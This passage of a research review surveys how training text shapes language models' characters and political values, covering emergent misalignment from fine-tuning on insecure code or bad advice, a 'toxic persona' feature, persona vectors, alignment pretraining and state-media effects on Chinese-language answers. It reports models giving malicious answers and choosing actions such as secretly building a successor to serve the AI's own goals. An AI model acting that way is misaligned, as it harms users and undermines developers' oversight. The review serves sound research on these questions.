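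One experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that a model only predicts text. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that announced a coin flip. On heads, the model would get a probability puzzle, and on tails, it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to come from the user. The shoggoth view and the operating-system view can both explain this result, so it provides little evidence for one over the other.

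The internal evidence may also be skewed. Features that survive from pretraining could be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, and if so, researchers would mostly find the ones from pretraining. The theory also does not predict how coherent a new character will be after fine-tuning, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out.

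The persona selection model doesn't specify how a language model sorts millions of writers and publications into characters, which is a more basic gap for the study of sources. An earlier hypothesis about truthfulness offers an account of this sorting.

### A truthful persona shared by many sources

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, 2023) asked how a model could separate truth from falsehood when nobody labels its training text as true or false. A model can learn what the BBC or a conspiracy site tends to claim, but no source covers every subject. The researchers suggest that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model can use these features to group the sources into one truthful persona, then apply the group's patterns to subjects that some of the sources never cover.

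They first looked for such a persona in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw answers based on popular misconceptions. A linear probe on the activations for the question alone predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful, with an F1 of about 0.65. That is better than guessing but far from reliable, and the probe may have detected false assumptions in the wording of some questions.

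Next, they fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. Human judges rated 58.0% of its answers truthful, up from 31.7%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 6.7%. Since the training facts helped little with the test questions, the model had probably learned a general tendency. Part of that tendency may have been a habit of answering "no", which is often correct on TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 30.7%.

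To find out whether truthful sources need to have something in common, Joshi and colleagues built an artificial world of arithmetic. Each training example had the form

a | x op y = z

where a names an invented source and op is an operator. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. A truthful source used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful source at most 20%.

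In one dataset, two sources were truthful about every operator and two were truthful about none. In the other, each of the four sources was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on each dataset. They then trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better, and their results varied less, when there was a truthful group.

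A second test used sources that the model had seen with only three of four operators. One of these sources had been truthful about all three. When the other sources fell into a truthful group and an untruthful group, the model used the true meaning of the fourth operator for this source too. Without such groups, it tended to use the false meaning, because the most similar source in training was wrong about that operator.

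The model seems to compute both answers before selecting one. Just before the model answered, probes recovered the true result at least 91% of the time and the false result at least 79% of the time, whichever source the equation named. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation were right less than half the time. If large models work similarly, fine-tuning could change which answer a model gives without teaching it new facts.

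This is good evidence that a model can generalise from agreement among its sources. It is weaker evidence about truth, because the "true" meanings were arbitrary. A group of sources that shared the same errors would have formed a persona just as easily. The model also had a label for every source, whereas a model trained on web pages would have to infer each source before assigning it to a group.

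### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

According to the persona selection model, this happens because the training examples are evidence of a malicious or sarcastic character. But most people who write insecure code are careless, so we might equally have expected the language model to infer an incompetent programmer. An example with invented numbers shows why the base rate might not matter for long. Suppose there are 1,000 careless programmers for every malicious one, and that a careless programmer leaves a flaw in 10% of answers and a malicious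 one in 90%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by nine. After four flawed answers in a row, the odds are 6,561 to 1,000 in favour of malice, and the training set contains 6,000 flawed answers.

Bayes' rule predicts at best the direction in which fine-tuning changes the model, not the size of the change. By the same reasoning, the fine-tuned model should be malicious nearly all the time, but GPT-4o's average alignment score fell only from 93.2 to 67.7 out of 100 when Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the training in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*.

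*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also interprets fine-tuning as a revision of what the model infers about the author of its training data. It discusses a rival account that involves no such inference, in which features that often occurred together in pretraining lie close together in activation space, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. Pretraining text matters in both accounts. The paper objects that the rival account is supported only by an intuitive derivation, without measurements of the gradients involved.

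### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the persona inside the model. They first showed that the effect is not specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

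They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using a 2.1-million-feature sparse autoencoder they had trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation on 44 test questions rose the most after fine-tuning, and steered the models with each one. Ten features stood out for causing misalignment in the original model and suppressing it in the fine-tuned ones.

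The strongest feature, number 10, is called the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a role. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. The rise in its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

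Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction, such as one for satirical bad advice and another for scathing reviews. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviour matched the effect of any single feature, so the models probably took on a blend of several characters.

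Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining creates these characters and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens them, because the characters make those answers easier to predict. The characters' other habits then appear elsewhere. The steering results support the fine-tuning part of this explanation. They do not show which documents created the features, because a passage can activate a feature without having helped form it.

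The toxic persona feature is also a weak indicator of a text's source. A villain's words can activate it in a novel, a script or a news report, so it seems to track who is speaking. It may still activate more strongly in some genres than in others, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

### Villains in web text

If a model learns its misaligned character from stories about villains, training on more of them might make it act like that character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. As in the OpenAI study, fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features for safety and being an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

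Vetter and colleagues then searched one million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did, even in models other than the one that wrote them.

The character of the text was therefore not enough. One plausible reason is that a story about a villain is evidence about the villain, whereas a harmful reply to a user is evidence about the assistant. Machine-written phrasing may also matter, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Because the experiment started from pretrained models, it can't show whether removing villains from the pretraining text would have prevented the features from forming.

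### A new character or a loss of character?

Costa and Vicente propose that emergent misalignment involves both a switch to a darker character and damage to the model's ability to keep characters apart. They call this damage persona-model collapse and attribute it to fine-tuning on harmful data.

In one study, four large models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, played 100 characters and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. The study compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on insecure or secure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. A measure of how consistently the models answered the same question in the same role fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of this loss came from fine-tuning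 of any kind.

For the largest Qwen3 model, they also measured how many directions the activations for 1,000 different characters occupied, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

Each λ_i is the variance along one direction. If the variance is spread evenly over n directions, PR equals n, and it falls as the variance concentrates in fewer of them. Moving every character the same distance towards evil would leave PR unchanged. In the last layer, PR was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was only half a percentage point.

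One direct objection to the persona account comes from role-play. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models fine-tuned on insecure code, answering without a role, gave high ratings to care, fairness and nearly everything else. If fine-tuning had simply selected one of these toxic characters, the two sets of ratings should have been similar.

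This counts against the simplest version of the persona account, in which one openly toxic character takes over. It counts less against a blend of characters, which the OpenAI features suggest. A deceptive character might also claim to value fairness. Costa and Vicente say that collapse and a shift to darker characters can happen together, and that the toxic persona feature could reflect either.

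A misaligned model can recover quickly, which is a reason to doubt that the damage is deep. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples removed almost all the misalignment. If the insecure code had destroyed the model's ability to represent distinct characters, so few examples would be unlikely to rebuild it. But Wang and colleagues did not repeat the role-play tests, so that ability could have stayed impaired after the harmful answers stopped.

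### Character directions early in pretraining

Directions for character traits form very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model.

At each checkpoint, they had the model continue descriptions of a person who either had the trait or had its opposite. A second model discarded any text that was incoherent or did not express the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of text that remained:

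v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | opposite)

They then steered the model along v while it wrote about neutral situations, and had the second model score the results for the trait from 0 to 100.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until a model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different speeds. The effect of the evil direction levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

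The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean an identical direction), but they could still steer the finished assistant towards the trait. Post-training on pairs of better and worse replies weakened the effect of the evil and sycophantic directions without removing it. This supports the claim that post-training works with characters learned in pretraining. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus 8B, except that evil directions from before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its assistant version.

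The study also tested whether a direction depends on the form of text it comes from. The table shows how many points the evil score rose when a direction from one form of text steered the model in another form.

| Direction taken from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

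The direction from narration worked better on dialogue than the direction from dialogue. Only the dialogue direction's effect on narration was small enough to be due to chance. The model therefore seems to represent an evil character in much the same way in a story as in a conversation, which is further evidence that models represent character and genre at least partly separately. But the model wrote all this text, and real novels and forums differ from each other in many more ways. Moskvoretskii and colleagues do not establish which training documents produce the directions.

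### More text about well-behaved AI

To learn whether pretraining text shapes the assistant's character, researchers have to change the text and train again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first model had ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, with other web text. The last two had the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

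The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, the assistant could build its successor to follow the developer's goals or secretly build it to follow the assistant's own. The added documents covered scenarios like those in the first column of results but not like those in the second.

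| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. Documents about badly behaved AI made little difference. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect the lack of a clear preference more than a misaligned character.

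All four models then went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking the assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, so the harm from bad examples did not last. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training.

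Developers may not need to start from scratch, because adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well. The cost was a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average scores on general benchmarks. But the added documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned them on harmful data. (Inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt so that it asks for the bad behaviour, is a more successful defence.)

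Because these pretraining runs were controlled, they are the strongest evidence that pretraining text affects an assistant's character. But the tests were simple, and a model that picks the aligned option in a written scenario may act differently in a long task with real tools. The researchers also trained each version only once.

The experiment varied what the text said about AI but not where the text came from. Both sets of added documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. Tice and colleagues did not test whether a well-behaved AI in a news article has more influence than one in a novel.

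### Personality after training on different sources

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) changed the source of the training text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on subsets of the Pile, sampling about 69 million tokens from each subset. They trained one model only on American legal documents, another only on old books from Project Gutenberg, and nine others on combinations, such as Stack Exchange with GitHub. Each model then took a 1,000-item personality test that scores five traits from 1 to 5. These are the results for the original model and four of the eleven others.

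| Further training | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Legal documents | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| Old books | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
| Medical papers and Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Stack Exchange and GitHub | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 |

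Wang, Zhuang and Liu conclude that further training on different text gives models distinct personalities. The differences are small, and it isn't clear that the original model had a personality for the training to change, because its scores were close to what random answers would give. Its averages on a five-point scale ranged from 3.07 to 3.33 and its standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44, while choosing answers at random would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. All eleven further-trained models scored lower on extraversion than the original, which suggests that further training in general lowers that score.

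The study also links the traits to features of the text, such as how often it contains commands, and describes these links as causal. But the experiment varied whole collections of text, so the frequency of commands changed along with topic and vocabulary. The collection with the most commands, which combined arXiv with mathematics problems, also did not produce an especially extraverted model (it scored 2.99).

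### Separating the source from the content

Most research on personas changes the content of the training text or the behaviour it shows, and some changes no training text at all.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did the source change? |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, arithmetic | Which invented sources agreed with one another | The pattern of agreement between sources changed |
| Joshi and colleagues, fine-tuning | Whether answers were truthful | No |
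| Wang and colleagues | Whether code or advice was correct | No |
| Costa and Vicente | Whether code was secure | No |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | How far pretraining had progressed | No |
| Tice and colleagues | How AI systems behaved in the text | No, except as a side effect of removing text about AI |
| Wang, Zhuang and Liu | Which collections the model trained on | Yes, along with the content |
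| Vetter and colleagues | Human-written documents or machine-written answers on the same themes | Yes, with similar content |

Vetter and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the source. They fine-tuned models on text with similar villainous themes but varied the type of author and the form of the text, and this determined whether the training reliably produced a misaligned assistant. Nobody has yet shown the same for pretraining, or for two websites that publish the same kind of text.

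## How do sources and languages shape the values a model expresses?

A model expresses values when it takes a position on a political or moral question, such as whether a country should admit more migrants. Two models can take different positions because they trained on different text, and a single model can take different positions when users ask the same question in different languages. Training text may also explain why a single model's answers vary by language. For example, much Chinese text comes from a country where the state controls the media, so a model might give more official-sounding answers in Chinese. Good evidence supports parts of this explanation, but the language of a question could also change the answer in other ways.

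### Partisan training text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and from Reddit, making six sets of similar size. They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each set. Then they gave each model the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to produce a social score and an economic score, each between −10 and 10.

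Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The clearest case was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average and news text by 0.64. Reddit users may state their opinions more openly than journalists do, so this difference doesn't show that models learn more from forums.

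For ordinary pretraining, the evidence is correlational. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training data of three open model families (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining data. They also compared the documents' stances on eight issues, such as migration and environmental protection, with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting advice websites. The correlation was 0.88. Most base models, which have had no post-training, also showed it, so post-training can't be the only cause.

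However, the pretraining datasets differed very little in their positions on the eight issues. A model's answers might therefore correlate about as well with another model's training data as with its own, and the study can't show that different text would have produced different answers.

### Official wording in Chinese training data

The largest investigation of sources and values is *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. It reports six linked studies. Five concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripted articles to print. Earlier research had traced about 530,000 newspaper articles to such scripts. The team added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology, and called the two collections state-coordinated media.

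The first study searched for this text in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. The team compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents and counted a match when their similarity reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Research assistants who read pairs just above this threshold judged that at least 85.6% involved copying. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24%.

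The team also reports that matching documents are 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares copied wording on any website with pages on a single website. It is fairer to search for wording from both sources in the same way. When the team did this, state-coordinated media had 12 times as many matches as Wikipedia.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest repeated official wording elsewhere, so their web addresses would not show who wrote it. Labeling each document with its website's name, as developers do in metadata conditioning, would not identify the original source of most of this text.

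Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text no more often than this.

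The official phrases were no easier to guess than the ordinary ones. In CulturaX, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the official ones. The models had therefore almost certainly trained on official wording, but memorising a phrase does not necessarily affect a model's political answers.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 documents. One version trained on scripted news articles. A second trained on other articles from Chinese newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. A third trained on Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding pages that resembled state-coordinated media. All the versions and the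 original model then received the same instruction training, mostly in English.

GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's, and chose the one more favourable to China. If training had made no difference, it would have chosen the new version's answer about half the time. It chose the new version's answer almost 80% of the time when that version had been trained on only 6,400 scripted articles.

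When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy, and the version trained on other news described a hybrid system.

The difference between the two kinds of news is the most informative result, because it shows that an article's origin can matter even when the publisher is the same kind of newspaper. But the model may not have identified the scripted articles as official. They may contain more praise of the government than other articles on the same broad topic, and the model could learn from that praise without representing its source.

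Training on ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the effect may therefore come from training on any Chinese text, although censorship and copying also affect web pages.

The effect of scripted news was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English. It also appeared when the team asked the questions in traditional Chinese characters, in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean. In that order, the three share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified characters in the articles. The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect may not be the same size in commercial models, because the scripted articles came at the end of pretraining and documents seen late in training tend to influence a model more.

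### The same question in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, the team asked commercial models the same questions in both languages. They translated each pair of GPT-3.5's answers into a single language, so the nine research assistants who compared them didn't know which language the question had been in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable 75.3% of the time for 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for 191 questions on other subjects.

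When a language model judged the answers, the gap appeared in all four models tested. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favourable in Chinese. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer websites.

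These experiments vary the language of the prompt, so they show that language affects the answer. They provide only correlational evidence about training sources, because Chinese and English training text differ in many ways besides their share of state media.

A model's developer can matter as well as the language. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o did for 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. DeepSeek's training data and post-training could both be responsible.

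### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media causes the gap between languages, the gap should be larger where the state controls more of the media. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The team asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in both the national language and English.

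The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. In countries with the freest press, the answer in the national language was about as favourable or less so. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports the same pattern in current models, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries.

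This evidence is correlational. The countries with the least press freedom in the study include Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Vietnam, and those with the most are Nordic and Baltic. The two groups also differ in wealth, history and the amount of text available online. A model might just give blander, more polite answers in a language it has seen less of.

The team checked for this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. If a model's answers in Turkmen were generally more polite, they should also have been more favourable to these two countries. Mostly they were not, although answers in the languages of countries with little press freedom were somewhat more favourable to China. The pattern also held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language.

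These checks make general politeness an unlikely explanation, but they can't separate state control from other reasons people write favourably about their own country. The researchers accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state media best explains all six together. They add in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence the models.

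### State media on the wider web

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) released a dataset of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. The researchers started with the outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by their funding, ownership and editorial control. They used a language model to generate possible web addresses for each outlet and checked them by hand. They then extracted every page with a matching address from two public pretraining datasets, FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. About half of the articles are repeats, which the researchers kept because models train on them too.

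Some state media, such as the BBC, counts as independent of government control, so the team reports controlled and independent outlets separately. The table shows some of the languages with the largest shares of state media.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
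| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Controlled outlets supply about 10% of all Uyghur pages. These outlets may not all support the same government, because the database classes the agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as controlled.

The share for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on state-media websites, whereas Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared. Since only 12% of the matches in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, a count by website would have found about 0.2% there too, though the two studies' datasets and lists of outlets differ. For countries where other websites copy official text, the new dataset probably understates how much of that text models train on.

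In English, state media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of pages, but the share of those pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The most recent jump came when many independent outlets blocked web crawlers. These shares are based on 2025 outlet ratings for every year. With the 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

### Retrieving state media

Li and colleagues tested how retrieving articles from their dataset affects a model's answers, but they did not train models on it. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country a disputed territory belongs to. The 720 questions covered 251 territories and were in the languages of the countries that claim each territory.

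In one condition, each question retrieved only articles from the country matching its language, so a question asked in Russian about Crimea retrieved Russian state media. This made answers differ more between languages, especially when the articles were in English and meant for foreign readers. The team measured bias as the difference in agreement with Wikipedia between answers in the language of the country controlling the territory and answers in the other claimants' languages. With English articles, the relative difference was over 100% for two of the models.

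Retrieving articles from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages, but these answers agreed least with Wikipedia. State media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of the 16 combinations of model and retrieval method and raised it in two.

The models' weights stayed fixed, so the retrieved text must have caused these changes in their political answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the publishers' identities affected the answers, because the articles' claims differed too.

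### When language makes little difference

Political answers don't always depend on the language of the question. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested 15 models on the same 239 voting-advice statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They analysed the six models whose answers stayed reasonably stable when the wording changed. Overall, answers in the other four languages did not differ significantly from those in English. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian.

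Similar answers could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all five languages, or that it has a separate set for each language and these happen to agree. To find out, Weeber and colleagues trained two of the models to prefer either left-leaning or right-leaning answers, using only English party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages, which is strong evidence that each model has one set of opinions across languages.

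This result may be compatible with the gap between Chinese and English. The five languages are closely related and come mostly from countries with a relatively free press. The statements also concerned general policies, such as free childcare, whereas Waight and colleagues asked about particular governments and leaders, which state media covers much more. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model has a separate set of values for each language.

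*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found larger effects. It tested nine models on 24 issues with five ways of prompting. Changing the prompt's language was particularly effective at changing a model's stance. The study infers that pretraining data plays a key role, which is plausible, but the experiment varied only the prompt, so other explanations are possible.

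### Changing the context but not the language

The kind of text a model is writing can change the values it expresses, even within a single language. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The study covers more than 1.2 million choices.

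In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. The team then compared each model's choices on each trait between every pair of contexts, for 300 comparisons in all. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these, while chance alone would produce about 5%. All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual when writing a video script, and countries of the Global North higher when they had no task.

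In another experiment, the team worked out how many units of one outcome a model would trade for another, such as lives saved in two different regions. Changing the context shifted these exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47, but the broad order of the models' priorities stayed much the same.

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the values a model expresses vary with the writing task partly because pretraining mixes sources with different values. A model asked to write a Reddit post may express the values of Reddit users. But the task also changes the audience, tone and sometimes the point of view, and a sensible human writer would adjust to those too. The results fit the idea that models associate values with sources, but the study didn't test it directly.

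Smaller cues, such as the choice of a term, can also affect a model's answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) put the same questions in the terms that each side of a political dispute prefers, and the models' answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used. Opponents of an inheritance tax, for instance, may call it a "death tax". Such terms are good clues to a text's source, but they also express an opinion.

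### Three explanations for the gap between languages

The language of a question might change a model's values in at least three ways. One is that language acts as a clue to the source. The probability of an answer to a question in language ℓ can be written as a sum over possible sources s:

p(answer | question in ℓ) = Σ_s p(s | question in ℓ) · p(answer | question in ℓ, s)

A question in simplified Chinese makes a mainland source more likely, which raises the first factor for sources that praise the government. The other two explanations concern the second factor, so they could produce a gap even if the model's answers didn't depend on the source. The answers might draw on different facts in each language, for example a leader's achievements in Chinese and the scandals in English. Or post-training might have affected the answers differently in the two languages.

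The first explanation is credible because the experiments on context and loaded terms show that models adjust their values to cues in the prompt. The second is credible because, in the experiments on disputed territories, changing the information available to a model was enough to change its answers. But nobody has shown that either process causes the gap between Chinese and English.

Post-training can change values. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes a model whose stance on immigration went from neutral to supportive during post-training. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave a psychological questionnaire to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The base version rated the world about as good and as safe as people do, while the post-trained version rated it lower on both. Neither study tested whether such changes differ between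 languages.

Two results suggest that post-training isn't the whole explanation. Waight and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 that had the same instruction training, so the differences between them must have come from the added documents. When Weeber and colleagues trained models on English manifestos, the effect extended beyond English. Post-training may still change the size of the gap. When Waight and colleagues translated the instruction training into Chinese, the effect of scripted news weakened.

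Different experiments would separate the three explanations:

- **Post-training:** Researchers could ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions in both languages. A gap that appeared only in the post-trained version could not come from pretraining text alone.
- **Recall:** They could put the same list of facts about a leader in the prompt in both languages. If different recall is the cause, the gap should shrink. Counting the facts that a model mentions unprompted would also help.
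- **Source:** They could keep the language the same and change the likely source. Writers in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional characters, so a model that treats the script as a clue should be less favourable to Beijing when the same question is in traditional characters. If the gap remained with the facts supplied, differences in recall would be an unlikely cause.

### Has anyone measured the source while the values changed?

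Most of these studies did not examine the models' internals, and none measured a model's internal representation of a text's source while the model's values changed.

Some related work has examined how models internally represent politics and culture. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which political perspective corresponded to roughly straight directions in activation space. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found sparse autoencoder features for particular countries' institutions and politics, and changing these features altered the cultural content of the text a model wrote. A direction for left-wing opinions or a feature for Chinese institutions does not represent where a text comes from, since a critic and a state newspaper can both write about the same institution.

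Activation patching experiments have come closer to answering the question of language and recall. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) copied activations from translated prompts into English ones to study how models come to give local or default answers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) found that copying activations from a prompt about one culture into a prompt about another could make a model favour the first culture's answer. But these experiments concern cultural knowledge, such as names from mythology, and a model can recall a culture's myths without expressing the political views common in that culture.

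Waight and colleagues' two sets of newspaper articles would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. Both sets are in the same language, come from the same group of newspapers and already match on broad topic, year and length. Researchers could train a probe to separate scripted from other articles, with tighter controls for topic and for praise of the government. They could then check whether questions in Chinese activate the probe's direction more than the same questions in English. If ablating that direction narrowed the gap in favourability, but ablating a random direction or a general direction for Chinese did not, the model would be using information about the source when it expresses a political opinion.

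## How can developers control what a model takes from its sources?

A developer who expects scripted news to skew a model's political answers can leave it out of the training data. But a model may need to know what a government says without adopting its views, so the developer might prefer to keep the text and change what the model learns from it. The developer can also steer the model's activations after training.

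### Filtering by website and topic

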